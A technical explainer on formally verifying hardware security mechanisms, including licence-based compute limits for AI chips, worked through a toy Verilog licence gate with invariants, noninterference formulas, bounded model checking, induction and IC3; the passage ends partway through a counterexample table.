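# Formal verification of hardware security mechanisms against software bypass

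## What is being proved, and against whom?

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a design meets its specification. Chip companies have long used it on arithmetic circuits and communication protocols. The narrower goal in security is to determine whether a circuit meant to enforce a rule, such as that one program cannot read another's memory, enforces it no matter what software the chip runs.

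Designers put such a rule in hardware because software protections have bugs, and whoever controls the operating system can often turn them off. A circuit has no off setting unless someone designed one in. But circuit designers also make mistakes. An Nvidia H100, a common AI accelerator, has about 80 billion transistors, and an error in its logic is usually much harder to repair after sale than an error in an application.

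### From program to silicon

A digital chip keeps its working data in registers, which are small rows of one-bit cells. At every tick of a clock signal, often more than a billion times a second, each register takes on a new value that the logic between the registers has computed from their old values and the chip's inputs. One such step is called a clock cycle.

Engineers write this logic at the register-transfer level (RTL), as code in a language such as Verilog that defines how each register's next value follows from the current ones. The code looks like a program, but all of it describes what happens at once in every cycle, rather than steps that run line by line. Mathematically, it is a finite state machine. *VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues, 2024), a method for proving memory protection in a processor, models the hardware as a set of states, a starting state, inputs, outputs,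 and two functions that yield the next state and the output. A "state" here means the combined contents of every register, buffer, cache and memory location.

The RTL has other layers above and below it. The top layer is software, meaning applications and the operating system that manages them. Firmware is code that runs on processors inside the chip's own control or security logic. Software and firmware both consist of instructions, and the instruction set architecture (ISA) specifies what each instruction does. For example, one instruction adds two numbers, and another loads a word from memory and fails if the program lacks permission to read it. The RTL determines how the circuit carries out each instruction and how many cycles it takes, which the ISA leaves open. Below the RTL is the netlist, a network of logic gates that a synthesis tool generates from the RTL. Other tools lay out the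 gates, and a factory turns the layout into silicon.

A proof can cover any of these layers, but by itself it holds only for that layer. CHERI, for example, attaches bounds and permissions to a program's pointers so that the program can narrow its access to memory but never widen it. Researchers have proved security theorems about the ISAs of two CHERI designs, an effort that Duque Antón and colleagues put at three to four person-years. These theorems do not carry over to a circuit that implements the ISA, because the circuit may depart from the ISA by mistake, or follow it exactly and still leak a secret through the number of cycles an operation takes.

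Circuits that depart from their specification have reached customers. *GhostWrite vulnerability breaks integrity of T-Head RISC-V CPU* (Michely, 2024) reported a flaw in the T-Head XuanTie C910 processor that let an ordinary program bypass memory protection and change data in physical memory. At least one cloud provider was renting out this processor.

Islam, Tabassum and colleagues write in *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* that security checks before manufacture work mainly on the RTL. A large part of the appeal is that a flaw found at that stage can be fixed by editing the code, whereas one found in silicon may require a new production run.

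### What counts as a bypass

Four kinds of mechanism come up often. Memory isolation keeps a program, or a device on the chip, from reading or changing memory that isn't its own. Secure boot checks a digital signature on the firmware before the chip runs it. Key storage lets the chip use a secret key, for example for signing, without letting any software read it. A root of trust is the small block whose keys and boot code a chip's other security functions rely on. One example is CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an open design for data-centre chips. It records what firmware the chip has booted, signs the record so that an outsider can check it, and keeps its device secrets in a vault that software cannot read.

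The fourth kind, a limit on use, is less familiar. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) divides it into a licence, which is a signed message permitting a certain amount of work; a meter, which counts the work; and a throttle, which slows or stops the chip once that amount has been used. Intel already offers a similar commercial product, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock certain functions of a chip. Petrie (2024) proposed a firmware version for AI chips in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* and thought that existing chips might support it within a year.

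A bypass is anything an attacker can do on the chip that breaks the rule, even if the mechanism itself works correctly. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) is a later proposal that moves the limit from firmware into circuits. It considers an attacker who rewrites a workload to use only the parts of the chip that no limiting circuit controls. Every limiter then works as designed, but the workload is not limited. The rule therefore has to be about the computing that the chip does, because a rule about the limiter alone would miss this attack.

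No statement about the circuit could rule out theft of the licence issuer's private key. A thief could sign unlimited licences, and a chip that accepted them would be working as designed, even though the scheme as a whole would fail.

### The licence gate

A circuit small enough to hold in the head makes all this easier to discuss. Call it the licence gate. It has one 3-bit register, `budget`, which can hold the values 0 to 7, and it controls a compute unit through a single wire, `enable`. The whole of it in Verilog is:

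```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)             budget <= 0;
  else if (sig_ok)       budget <= 4;
  else if (budget != 0)  budget <= budget - 1;

assign enable = (budget != 0);
```

The first line means "at every clock tick". After a reset the budget is 0 and the compute unit is off. When a licence arrives and passes its signature check, the signal `sig_ok` goes to 1 and the budget becomes 4, a number called N from here on. In every other cycle in which the unit is enabled, the budget falls by 1. One licence therefore buys four cycles of computing:

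| Cycle | `sig_ok` | `budget` | Compute unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | off |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | on |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | on |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | on |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | on |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | off |

If a second licence had arrived in cycle 3, the budget would have gone back to 4, not up to 7, because a licence overwrites the register. Users who renew early lose their remaining budget, but nobody can accumulate licences for later.

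The closest published counterpart is the security block in Petrie's 2025 proposal. Its allowance also starts at 0 when the chip powers on, falls by one with each operation and halts the logic at 0, though in Petrie's design a licence adds to it. Petrie proposes thousands of these blocks across one chip, each with its own signature checker. He estimates 40,000 transistors per block, most of them for the checker, so 10,000 blocks would take up about half a percent of an H100.

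Software reaches the licence gate over a bus, a set of shared wires. In any cycle it can put any value on the bus, including a genuine licence, a forged one, half of one, or noise. The signature checker, a separate circuit, reads the bus and raises `sig_ok` when it accepts a licence. Software is supposed to have no other way to affect `sig_ok` or `budget`, but somebody would have to check whether that holds for a whole chip, with its debug ports and many other connections.

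The gate also depends on the checker never accepting the same licence twice. If it did, an attacker could save one licence and resend it every four cycles, and the gate would keep enabling the compute unit, just as its code prescribes. Petrie's design defends against this with a nonce, a fresh 128-bit random number that the block generates and a licence must match, so an old licence no longer works. The random number generator is therefore part of the trusted computing base, along with the signature checker, because both must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

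### Three attackers

The software adversary can run any code on the chip's untrusted processors, in any order and for as long as they like, but has no physical access to the hardware. Threat models differ in how much of the code this attacker controls. In *VeriCHERI*, the attacker is one of several tasks that a trusted operating system switches between. In the Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance assumes a much stronger attacker for the most valuable assets, one who controls all the code on the chip that can be changed, including Caliptra's own updatable firmware.

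For a limit on use, it seems right to assume that the operating system is hostile. Most chip security is meant to protect a user from somebody else, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that when a chip monitors compliance with a regulation or a treaty, the attacker may be its own user. That user probably administers the machine and can replace the operating system, so a proof that assumes the operating system is well-behaved would be worth little.

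The software adversary can also use timing attacks, although published threat models do not all classify them the same way. OpenTitan's *Lightweight Threat Model*, written for another open root of trust, lists measuring execution time among physical-access attacks, while CHIPS Alliance counts it as a logical attack. The second classification fits better because a program can time its own operations without laboratory equipment. Timing matters a good deal for key storage, where a difference of a few cycles may reveal part of a key, but hardly matters for the licence gate, which holds no secret.

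The next attacker also runs only software, but uses it to cause physical faults in the hardware. The best-known case is RowHammer, in which a program reads the same rows of a memory chip so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows it isn't allowed to write to. Islam and colleagues describe their own early work on RowHammer and other faults in AI accelerators that several customers share. The attacks they studied leave the victim's AI model running but make it misclassify chosen inputs.

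The last kind of attacker has physical access to the chip. OpenTitan distinguishes passive measurement, such as of power consumption or electromagnetic radiation, from fault injection, which uses voltage changes, lasers or electromagnetic pulses to push the chip outside its specification. With enough money, the attacker can also open the package and edit the wiring with a focused ion beam. Designers differ on how many of these attacks they try to resist. CHIPS Alliance excludes attacks that open the package, whereas Petrie wants thousands of separate blocks, largely because an attacker would then have to defeat most of them on every chip without breaking the surrounding logic.

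An ordinary RTL proof addresses only the software adversary, not the other two. In the RTL, a register changes only as the code specifies, and a fault is a change that the code does not specify. Suppose the licence gate's `budget` has run out and holds 000 in binary. If a voltage glitch flips the leftmost bit, `budget` becomes 100, or 4, and the compute unit runs for four unlicensed cycles. This does not falsify any theorem about the Verilog above, because the chip has briefly stopped behaving as the Verilog describes. Researchers can add faults to the model and prove that the design withstands those too. Islam and colleagues mention one such tool, SoFI, and note that it may fail to assess entirely new kinds of fault injection.

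### Why testing is not enough

The claim about the licence gate covers every program that could be written for the chip, whereas a test covers only one. Engineers narrow the gap with fuzzing, running huge numbers of random or partly random inputs and looking for odd behaviour. In *RISCover*, Thomas, García Arribas and colleagues (2025) found GhostWrite by running the same short instruction sequences on eight commercial processors and investigating wherever one disagreed with the majority. Their tool runs up to 59,205 instructions per second on a single core, and most of the bugs it found took only seconds or minutes to appear.

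But there are far too many possible programs to test them all. The processors in that experiment use instructions of up to 32 bits, which allows roughly a billion possible full-length instructions. At the tool's top speed, one core could run each of them once in about five hours. Trying every pair would take about a million years, even without varying the data the instructions work on. Thomas and colleagues therefore choose their sequences at random, with a bias towards rarely used instructions, and acknowledge that fuzzing cannot prove the absence of bugs.

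A flaw rare enough to survive billions of random tests is often tolerable if it can only be triggered by accident, but not if an attacker can choose the input. Suppose a designer of the licence gate left in a test feature that sets `budget` to 4 whenever one particular 128-bit pattern crosses the bus. A random pattern would trigger it with probability 1 in 2^128, so random testing would almost certainly never find it, but anyone who had read the RTL could trigger it at will.

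Engineers also can't just run the design for longer, because software simulation of RTL is slow. Even emulation, which runs the design on special hardware before the chip exists, reaches only megahertz speeds for large chips, according to *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (Rahman, Saha and colleagues, 2026). At one megahertz, emulating one second of a one-gigahertz chip's operation takes about 17 minutes.

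A proof avoids the problem because the circuit never receives a whole program. The licence gate receives only a value on the bus in each cycle, and a proof can leave that value open, so its conclusion holds for every possible value. Rahman and colleagues describe the result as exhaustive within its scope, since a successful proof rules out a whole class of violations for the modelled design under the stated assumptions. They also consider formal verification alone rarely sufficient for a full system, partly because the number of states explodes and partly because realistic software and operating environments are hard to model.

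Finished chips therefore still need to be tested. Thomas and colleagues found that the C910 hardware differs from the source code released for it, so a proof about that code would not have shown how the chips in customers' machines behave.

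## How is "no program can get round it" written as a formula?

The formula covers every program without including programs explicitly, because it ranges over every value that software could put on the wires it can reach, in every cycle.

### Software as a free input

A proof about all software leaves the state machine's software-controlled inputs unconstrained, so they can take any value, which can change from cycle to cycle. Languages for such proofs often have a command for this, `havoc`, which replaces a value with an arbitrary one. In *Formal Specification and Verification of Secure Information Flow for Hardware Platforms*, Cheang (2023) models the design M as running together with an adversary A and asks whether the pair satisfies the property.

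The licence gate has one such input, `sig_ok`. Over 20 cycles, this input can take about a million sequences of values, and a 64-bit bus allows 2^64 values in a single cycle. The tool treats the value as an unknown instead of trying each possibility, much as a proof in algebra holds for every x. Duque Antón and colleagues treat memory addresses the same way. Their model contains one address that the tool can choose freely. It stands for any location the attacker isn't allowed to access, so they don't have to list every way an operating system could divide up memory.

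When inputs are unconstrained, the tool also checks combinations of values that no real program could produce, so the proof covers more than it has to. As a result, the tool may report a violation that no program can cause. Someone then has to add and justify an assumption that excludes that case.

Engineers also have to decide which signals count as software-controlled. In *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023), the attacker may observe and control every signal, register and memory location outside one small enclave, the block that handles the keys and the unencrypted data. The proof therefore holds even if the rest of the chip has bugs.

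Some properties hold only when the inputs are constrained. *SecIC3* (2026) tests whether secret data can affect the timing of ten open-source designs, including arithmetic units and two processor cores. All ten fail when every input is free, and all ten pass under suitable input constraints. In Sodor, one of the processors, only some instructions have timing that depends on their data, and the useful theorem covers the others. That is enough for a programmer who wants to protect a key and can avoid the leaky instructions. Such a constraint would be worthless for a limit on use, because the attacker picks the instructions.

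### One run or two

Many security rules are about a single run of the chip. The simplest kind is an invariant, a condition that is true after reset and stays true after every clock cycle. For the licence gate, `budget <= 4` is an invariant because no sequence of inputs after a reset takes the register above 4, even though it can hold values up to 7. Logicians write this as G(budget ≤ 4), where G means "in every cycle".

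Secrecy can't be expressed this way. Suppose a program reads a memory cell and gets 1. Nothing in that run shows whether the 1 came from somebody else's key or would have been there anyway. To find out, one has to change only the key, repeat the run, and see whether the program still gets 1.

Noninterference turns this comparison into a formula. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, credits the idea to Goguen and Meseguer and uses it for both secrecy and protection against tampering. The tool receives two copies of the design. A prime (′) marks the second copy, P is the complete state of the processor, and the attacker's capabilities divide memory into a public part, which the attacker may access, and a protected part. Duque Antón and colleagues then write:

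```
Confidentiality:
AG( public = public′ and P = P′  →  AG( public = public′ and P = P′ ) )

Integrity:
AG( protected = protected′  →  AG( protected = protected′ ) )
```

AG means "in every possible run, in every cycle". In the confidentiality formula, the copies start out equal except in protected memory, and AG requires them to stay equal everywhere else. This excludes any program that reads a protected key. It also excludes one that infers the key from timing, because P includes every register in the processor, so the copies would differ as soon as one finished an operation a cycle before the other. The formula doesn't exclude a program that fills protected memory with zeros, because that program does the same thing in both copies.

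In the integrity formula, by contrast, only the protected parts of the two copies start out equal. Everything else may differ, including the attacker's code. The copies can therefore run different attacks, or one can run an attack and the other a harmless program, and protected memory must end up the same in both. This rules out overwriting another program's data or replacing a mechanism's firmware, but allows the attacker to read all of that data and firmware.

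*Sockeye* (2025), a language for checking chips against their reference manuals, includes a small confidentiality example. Addresses below 0x300 are secret and can hold any values in each copy, while the rest of memory starts out equal. After one step, the tool picks an arbitrary address from 0x300 up, and the two copies must still hold the same value there.

Versions of noninterference differ in when they compare the copies. According to Cheang, the classical definition compares only the final states, so it misses an attacker who runs in between and observes intermediate states. Observational determinism, a later version, compares the copies at every step. Chip proofs need this stricter version because software that shares a chip with its victim can observe the chip's state at any time.

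Strict noninterference is too strong for the licence gate, because software is supposed to affect `budget` by delivering a genuine licence. Barthe describes a variant, intransitive noninterference, in which information may flow only through specific channels. Here the permitted channel is the signature checker. The property is that if two copies start with equal budgets and receive the same values of `reset` and `sig_ok` in every cycle, their budgets stay equal, whatever else software does to the chip. The secret test feature described earlier would violate this property, which the tool would show by sending the triggering pattern to only one copy. Key storage needs a similar exception, because a signature has to depend on the key that made it. The formula must let the key affect that output and no other.

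### When the mechanism has to act

A processor that freezes after reset satisfies every formula so far, because it leaks and overwrites nothing. If a mechanism has to do something, such as sound an alarm or check a meter, an attacker may be able to defeat it by keeping it from running.

Cheang leaves availability out because the platforms he studies do not typically guarantee it. *GAROTA* (Aliaj, De Oliveira Nunes and Tsudik, 2021) addresses availability for microcontrollers, the small, cheap processors inside sensors and appliances. One of its examples is a temperature sensor that has to sound an alarm above a threshold even if malware controls all of its ordinary software. An interrupt, a hardware signal that makes the processor pause its current task, starts the alarm code. Malware could prevent that by disabling interrupts or redirecting this one to other code.

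The goal is a liveness property, a statement that something eventually happens:

```
G( trigger → F( PC = TCB_min ) )
```

F means "at some later point". PC is the address of the current instruction, and TCB_min is the address where the trusted alarm code starts. Whenever the trigger fires, the processor must eventually reach that code. A small circuit beside the processor enforces this by resetting the chip if untrusted software tries to modify program memory, change the interrupt's settings or turn interrupts off. A second property requires the trusted code either to run to its end undisturbed or to start again. Malware can't keep the trusted code in an endless loop of resets, because a reset switches off both interrupts and DMA, and that code runs before any other software can turn them back on.

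Aliaj and colleagues prove that their circuit blocks these attacks, but they do not verify the processor. They assume that a trigger leads to the trusted code as long as the settings are intact and interrupts remain enabled. They also leave the correctness of the alarm code to whoever writes it.

"Eventually" can also be too weak, because it allows any delay, even a year. Where time matters, the property should set a deadline, for example that the trusted code starts within 1,000 cycles.

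Whether a limit on use needs liveness depends on what happens when the mechanism does nothing. In the firmware design that Petrie proposed in 2024, the chip halts only if the firmware gets to compare the usage meter with the licensed amount, so an attacker who prevents the comparison has unlimited use. With the licence gate, the budget reaches 0 and the compute unit stops unless a new licence arrives, so blocking licences only hurts the user. The embedded off-switch that Petrie proposed later is based on the same reasoning, since no one can reliably send a stop signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place. But the chip's owner also benefits from liveness, because a gate that ignored genuine licences would be a way to disable the machine. Petrie lists preventing this as a goal alongside stopping unauthorised use.

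### Instruction manual or security goal

Engineers can derive a processor's properties from its ISA specification or write the security goal down directly. The first method turns the description of each instruction into a property, such as that a load outside its permitted bounds must fail. These properties are concrete, and anyone can compare them with the specification. Duque Antón and colleagues object that even if all the security-related instructions pass, another part of the design may still break the rule, and the checks miss timing leaks. They start from the two noninterference formulas instead, so they need no ISA specification. Their method doesn't check whether the processor adds correctly, and they expect engineers to use it together with ordinary functional checks.

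A circuit can leak a secret even if it conforms to a specification that has been proved secure. *A Verified Information-Flow Architecture* (2015) warns that some forms of noninterference do not carry over when the specification leaves choices open. Suppose a specification allows a public register to hold either 0 or 1 after some operation. The specification reveals nothing about a secret bit, since both results are possible whatever the secret is. A circuit that always copies the secret bit into the register also conforms, because each value it produces is allowed, but it leaks the secret completely. The two-copy formulas above would reject the specification itself, since two copies could make different choices.

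*Granite* (2026) keeps the ISA specification but adds a record of what each program may leak when it runs. The proof shows that the circuit's traces are equivalent to the specification's, so noninterference carries over to the RTL. A separate analysis checks whether a given program keeps its secrets out of the leakage record. It may reject safe programs but never accepts an unsafe one, and it approved a compiled version of the Salsa20 cipher in under a second. The final theorem is about only the program and the RTL. The specification is not part of the trusted computing base, because a mistake in it could make the proof fail but couldn't make the theorem false.

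No ISA defines what a licence gate should do, so somebody has to write the security goal for a limit on use from scratch, and can easily leave something out.

### The licence gate's property

The invariant `budget <= 4` poorly expresses the licence gate's purpose. If a designer wired `enable` permanently to 1, the compute unit would run for ever, yet `budget` would never exceed 4. The property therefore has to count what the compute unit does.

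Engineers do this with auxiliary code, which observes the design during the proof and never becomes part of the chip. Here it is a counter called `used`, which counts the enabled cycles since the last accepted licence:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset || sig_ok)  used <= 0;
  else if (enable)      used <= used + 1;

assert property (@(posedge clk) used <= 4);
```

The last line is the property that `used` is at most N, which is 4 here. In the four-cycle run shown earlier, `used` rises from 0 to 4 while `budget` falls from 4 to 0, and then both stop. The property holds for every sequence of `sig_ok` values, and a tool can prove it by induction. If `enable` were stuck at 1, the tool would report a run in which `used` reaches 5.

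The replay attack described earlier defeats the limit without violating this property. Suppose the signature checker doesn't record past licences, and an attacker sends the same licence in cycles 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on. Each time, `used` goes back to 0 and the compute unit keeps running. `used` never exceeds 3, so the property holds and its proof is correct.

Because `sig_ok` is a free input, the theorem holds whether the accepted licences are new, old or forged. It even covers the run in which `sig_ok` is 1 in every cycle, so that `used` stays at 0 and the unit runs indefinitely. The theorem limits the computing per acceptance, but the regulator wanted to limit the computing per licence issued.

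A formula closer to that goal needs two other counters. Let `total` be the number of enabled cycles over the chip's whole life, and `issued` the number of licences that the issuer has signed for it. The property becomes:

```
total <= 4 * issued
```

A replayed licence raises `total` but not `issued`, so the plain gate fails as soon as one licence has been used for a fifth cycle. Proving the new property requires modelling the signature checker and whatever the chip stores about past licences, as well as the gate, and assuming that nobody can forge a signature.

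An attacker can also target the chip's record of past licences. In Petrie's firmware design, every licence has a number, and the chip accepts only numbers higher than any it has used before. If that record is in ordinary flash memory, an attacker can save a copy before using a licence and restore it afterwards to use the licence again. Signing the record doesn't help, since the old copy also has a valid signature. A model that treats the record as a protected register would yield a proof, but the proof wouldn't apply to a chip that keeps the record in rewritable memory. For that chip, the model should treat the record as a free input, like everything else the attacker can set. Petrie prefers to use eFuses, which are bits that the chip can set but never clear, though a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare.

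The random nonce in Petrie's off-switch proposal raises a different difficulty. He puts the chance that a new nonce matches one from an earlier licence at about 10^-25, which is negligible in practice. But a proof tool that treats the random number as a free input ignores probability and will immediately pick the same number twice, so the proof has to assume that nonces never repeat. Petrie also describes a block that combines its own identity with a counter in one-way memory. Engineers could prove that this block never repeats a nonce, provided that writing to the memory works. Petrie notes that writing depends on an external high voltage, which an attacker may be able to cut off.

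### Proofs of nothing

The replay gap comes from a property that is true but too weak. A property can also be vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because the situation it is meant to constrain never arises. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example "every request must be followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never receives a request satisfies this even if it has no way to acknowledge one. Similarly, if an engineer forgot to connect the signature checker, so that `sig_ok` was always 0, the licence gate would satisfy `used <= 4` vacuously because the compute unit would never run.

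Contradictory assumptions are worse, because they make anything provable. Suppose one engineer assumes that a licence arrives at least once every 100 cycles, to model normal operation, and another assumes that licences are at least 1,000 cycles apart, to model the issuer's policy. A proof tool looks for a run that meets all the assumptions and breaks the property. Since no run can meet both of these assumptions, the tool finds none and reports `used <= 4` as proved. It would also report `used > 4` or `0 = 1` as proved.

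Researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, cited by Gurfinkel and Chechik, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first formal runs on a new hardware design. They found a real problem in the design, the property or the assumptions each time.

A property of the form "if A then B" holds trivially if A is never true, so the usual defence is to have the tool find an example as well as a proof. In *Verify the Verifier* (2026), the commercial tool JasperGold checks for every such property that the design can reach a state where A is true. For the licence gate, the tool would look for a run in which `used` reaches 4. If it can't find one, either no licence ever gets through or the assumptions rule out every run that uses one up.

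Another test replaces the conclusion with an arbitrary one. If the old proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) applies this test to mathematical theorems that AI systems have translated into formal language. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted the test, because it had passed a check of its meaning even though two of its assumptions could not both be true. *LASA* (2025), which has a language model write security properties for chips, instead asks the model to test each property against nine rules for vacuity. A mechanical check seems preferable where a tool can settle the question.

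None of these tests catches an assumption that is consistent but rules out something software can do. If an engineer assumes that software never writes to a certain debug register, plenty of runs remain, licences get used up, and the tool finds every example it looks for. But the proof covers only programs that leave the register alone, and an attacker's program could write to it.

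## How can a tool check every program at once?

Model checking works on the states of the circuit, so it doesn't need a list of programs. The tool translates the RTL and a property into logic. It then either proves that no reachable state violates the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of states and inputs that ends in a violation.

If the licence gate's counter `used` has three bits, like `budget`, the two registers have 64 possible pairs of values, written (budget, used) from here on. Only six pairs can occur after a reset: (0,0), (4,0), (3,1), (2,2), (1,3) and (0,4). A tool could visit all six. But each extra register bit doubles the number of possible states, and even small processors have thousands of bits. This growth, known as state explosion, rules out visiting states one by one, so today's tools work with formulas that describe whole sets of states.

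### From Verilog to a formula

A synthesis program first reduces the RTL to one Boolean formula per register bit, which gives the bit's next value. *SecIC3* uses the open-source program Yosys for this step and gets a network made only of AND gates and inverters. If the three bits of `budget` are b2, b1 and b0, from left to right, the formula for the last one is:

```
next(b0) = NOT reset AND NOT sig_ok AND NOT b0 AND (b2 OR b1)
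```

The bit becomes 1 only when the budget counts down from 2, 4 or 6 to an odd number. A licence sets the budget to 4, which is 100 in binary, so the bit is then 0.

Together these formulas make up the transition relation, which is true for a state, a set of inputs and a next state exactly when the circuit can make that step. The tool passes this relation to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a Boolean formula true or proves that none exist. `sig_ok` is a free input, so the solver can choose its value too.

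### Checking from reset

The simplest use of the solver is bounded model checking. The tool starts from the reset state, chains together a fixed number of copies of the transition relation, one per clock cycle, and checks whether any state along the chain violates the property.

Suppose the designer of the licence gate typed 5 instead of 4 in the line that loads a new licence. Loading a licence then takes the gate from (0,0) to (5,0), and the countdown passes through (4,1), (3,2), (2,3) and (1,4) before reaching (0,5) on the sixth step, where `used` exceeds 4. A six-step check finds the mistake and prints the run that exposes it, while a five-step check passes the faulty gate. If a licence allowed a million cycles of computing, the tool would have to chain more than a million copies to find the same mistake.

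For the correct gate, five steps are enough to reach every possible state. For most real designs, nobody knows how many steps are enough, so a bounded check that finds no violation doesn't rule one out in later cycles. In the *SecIC3* tests, which allowed an hour per task, the best result for a floating-point multiplier was that its timing leaks nothing in the first 15 cycles. For a floating-point divider, the best result covered the first 103 cycles, about a tenth of a microsecond at one gigahertz.

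Bounded checks are still good at finding bugs, and their counterexamples are always genuine because every run starts from reset. But they can't rule out a bypass that first appears after the last cycle checked, such as at cycle 104, and an attacker with months to spare can wait that long.

### Induction

A tool can use induction to prove that a property holds no matter how long the hardware runs. It checks that the property holds after reset, and that no single step can lead from a state where it holds to one where it fails.

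`used <= 4` passes the first check, since `used` starts at 0, but fails the second. The solver returns the state (1,4) with no new licence. The compute unit is on, so `used` goes up to 5. The real gate can never reach (1,4), because a licence that has allowed four cycles has a budget of 0 left. The second check assumes only that `used` is at most 4, which is true of 40 of the 64 states. Seven of those, with `used` at 4 and a budget between 1 and 7, lead directly to a violation.

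The way out is to prove something stronger. In every reachable state, the cycles already used and the cycles still available add up to no more than one licence:

```
used + budget <= 4
```

Whatever happens in a cycle, the sum stays within the limit:

| Event | Next `budget` | Next `used` | Next sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Licence accepted | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No licence, budget above 0 | `budget` − 1 | `used` + 1 | unchanged |
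| No licence, budget 0 | 0 | `used` | unchanged |

Since `budget` can't be negative, `used` is at most 4 whenever the sum is at most 4. The proof needed only one copy of the transition relation, yet it covers runs of any length.

A condition like this is called an inductive invariant. *Interplay of Efficient Model Checking and Secure Processor Design* (Dong, Wang and colleagues) defines it by three requirements: it is true in the starting state, every step preserves it, and it implies the property. An inductive invariant can also be true in states that never occur. Fifteen states satisfy `used + budget <= 4`, and nine of them never occur, but this is harmless because no step leads from any of the fifteen to a state outside the set.

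A variant called k-induction sometimes works without the stronger condition. The tool assumes that the property held in k consecutive cycles instead of just one. The gate can reach `used = 5` only by counting up from `used = 0` with a budget of at least 5, for example along (7,0), (6,1), (5,2), (4,3), (3,4) and (2,5). The property holds in the first five states, so k = 5 isn't enough. With k = 6 the proof succeeds, because no state that satisfies the property leads to (5,0), (6,0) or (7,0). The tool also has to check the first six cycles after reset.

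For the licence gate, k is always two more than the number of cycles a licence grants. A licence for a million cycles would need a k of about a million, whereas the invariant about the sum would still pass in one step.

### Finding the invariant

Somebody had to think of adding the two registers. That's easy for a six-bit circuit, but the proof for a processor can need thousands of such conditions. Engineers write some by hand, and language models have begun to propose others, but the standard automatic method is a 2011 algorithm called IC3, or property-directed reachability.

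IC3 keeps a series of formulas called frames. Frame 0 is the reset state. Frame 1 includes every state that the design can reach within one step, frame 2 every state within two, and so on, though these frames may also include states that the design can't reach. When the newest frame contains a state that violates the property, IC3 uses a solver to look for a predecessor in the frame before. If the solver finds one, IC3 repeats the search from that predecessor, one frame further back. On the licence gate, this search could run backwards from (0,5) through (1,4), (2,3), (3,2) and (4,1) to (5,0). The only predecessor of (5,0) is (6,7), which already violates the property, so the trail ends there and IC3 can exclude these states from its frames. If a trail leads back to reset, it is a real counterexample.

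IC3 generalises from each state it shows to be unreachable, because excluding states one at a time would bring back state explosion. It drops as many of the state's bit values as it can while the solver still confirms that nothing matching the rest is reachable, then excludes everything that matches. The proof is finished when two neighbouring frames are the same, because a further step then adds no states. That frame is an inductive invariant. For the licence gate, the invariant would be a list of conditions on individual bits, which might not resemble `used + budget <= 4` but would serve the same purpose. Anyone who distrusts the search can repeat the three checks on the finished invariant with another solver.

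Houdini, an older algorithm, starts with a large set of guessed conditions and removes every guess that fails after reset or that a step can break. It stops when any step that starts with all the remaining guesses true also ends with them true. Suppose the guesses for the licence gate are `used = 0`, `used <= 4`, `budget <= 4`, `used + budget = 4` and `used + budget <= 4`. The fourth fails at reset, where both registers are 0. The first fails once the compute unit has run for a cycle. The other three remain, which completes the proof.

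A wrong guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof, so a tool can guess freely, as *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016) points out. With n guesses, Houdini finishes in at most n + 1 rounds, according to *Invariant Synthesis for Incomplete Verification Engines* (2017). But it can also discard a true guess. Without the guess about `used + budget`, it would reject `used <= 4`, because the state (1,4) satisfies the remaining guesses and leads to a violation. Houdini never adds guesses of its own, so whether the proof succeeds depends on the initial list.

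### Starting from any state

Interval property checking applies the same reasoning to properties that span a few clock cycles. The solver considers every starting state that meets the property's assumptions, not just the reset state. This covers any such state a chip reaches, whether ten cycles or ten years after reset, so a property that passes holds however long the chip has been running.

Some counterexamples are false because the solver can start in states like (1,4) that the design never enters. An engineer has to look at each counterexample and decide whether it could really occur. If it couldn't, the engineer writes an invariant that excludes the starting state, proves the invariant by induction and runs the check again. If the engineer has mistaken a real attack for a false alarm, the proof will fail, because the starting state is reachable and no correct proof can exclude it. Without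 the proof, the invariant is only an assumption, and it may exclude a real attack from the check.

Duque Antón and colleagues used this method on CHERIoT Ibex, a small processor with CHERI's restricted pointers. Their main invariant is that no pointer available to the attacker's task gives access to a protected address. This invariant has to cover every register and buffer that can hold a pointer. If the engineers leave one out, the solver starts with a pointer to protected memory already there and reports a break-in.

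Their invariant failed nine times, each within about a minute, and each failure revealed a register or buffer they had missed. The tenth version passed in 15 minutes. It covered 40 places: 31 general-purpose registers, seven special registers, the register that limits where instructions may come from, and one buffer in the processor's pipeline. The longest run for any property took 31 minutes on a workstation, while the whole study took about two months of one person's work. Most of the effort was therefore human, though Duque Antón and colleagues expect the invariants to be largely reusable on similar processors.

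### A forgotten debug register

Suppose an engineer wants to set the budget by hand while testing the licence gate, adds a line for that purpose, and nobody removes it:

```
always @(posedge clk)
  if (reset)             budget <= 0;
  else if (dbg_write)    budget <= bus[2:0];
  else if (sig_ok)       budget <= 4;
  else if (budget != 0)  budget <= budget - 1;
```

When software writes to the debug register, `dbg_write` goes to 1 and the budget takes its value from the last three wires of the bus. Both are inputs that software controls, so the tool leaves them free. The proof of `used + budget <= 4` now fails at once, because a single write can take the sum from 0 to 7. A bounded check of the original property gives a run that starts at reset:

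| Cycle | `dbg_write` | `bus[2:0]` | `sig_ok` | `budget` | `used` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | any | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | any | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | any | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | any | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | any | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 0 | any | 0 | 2 | 5 |

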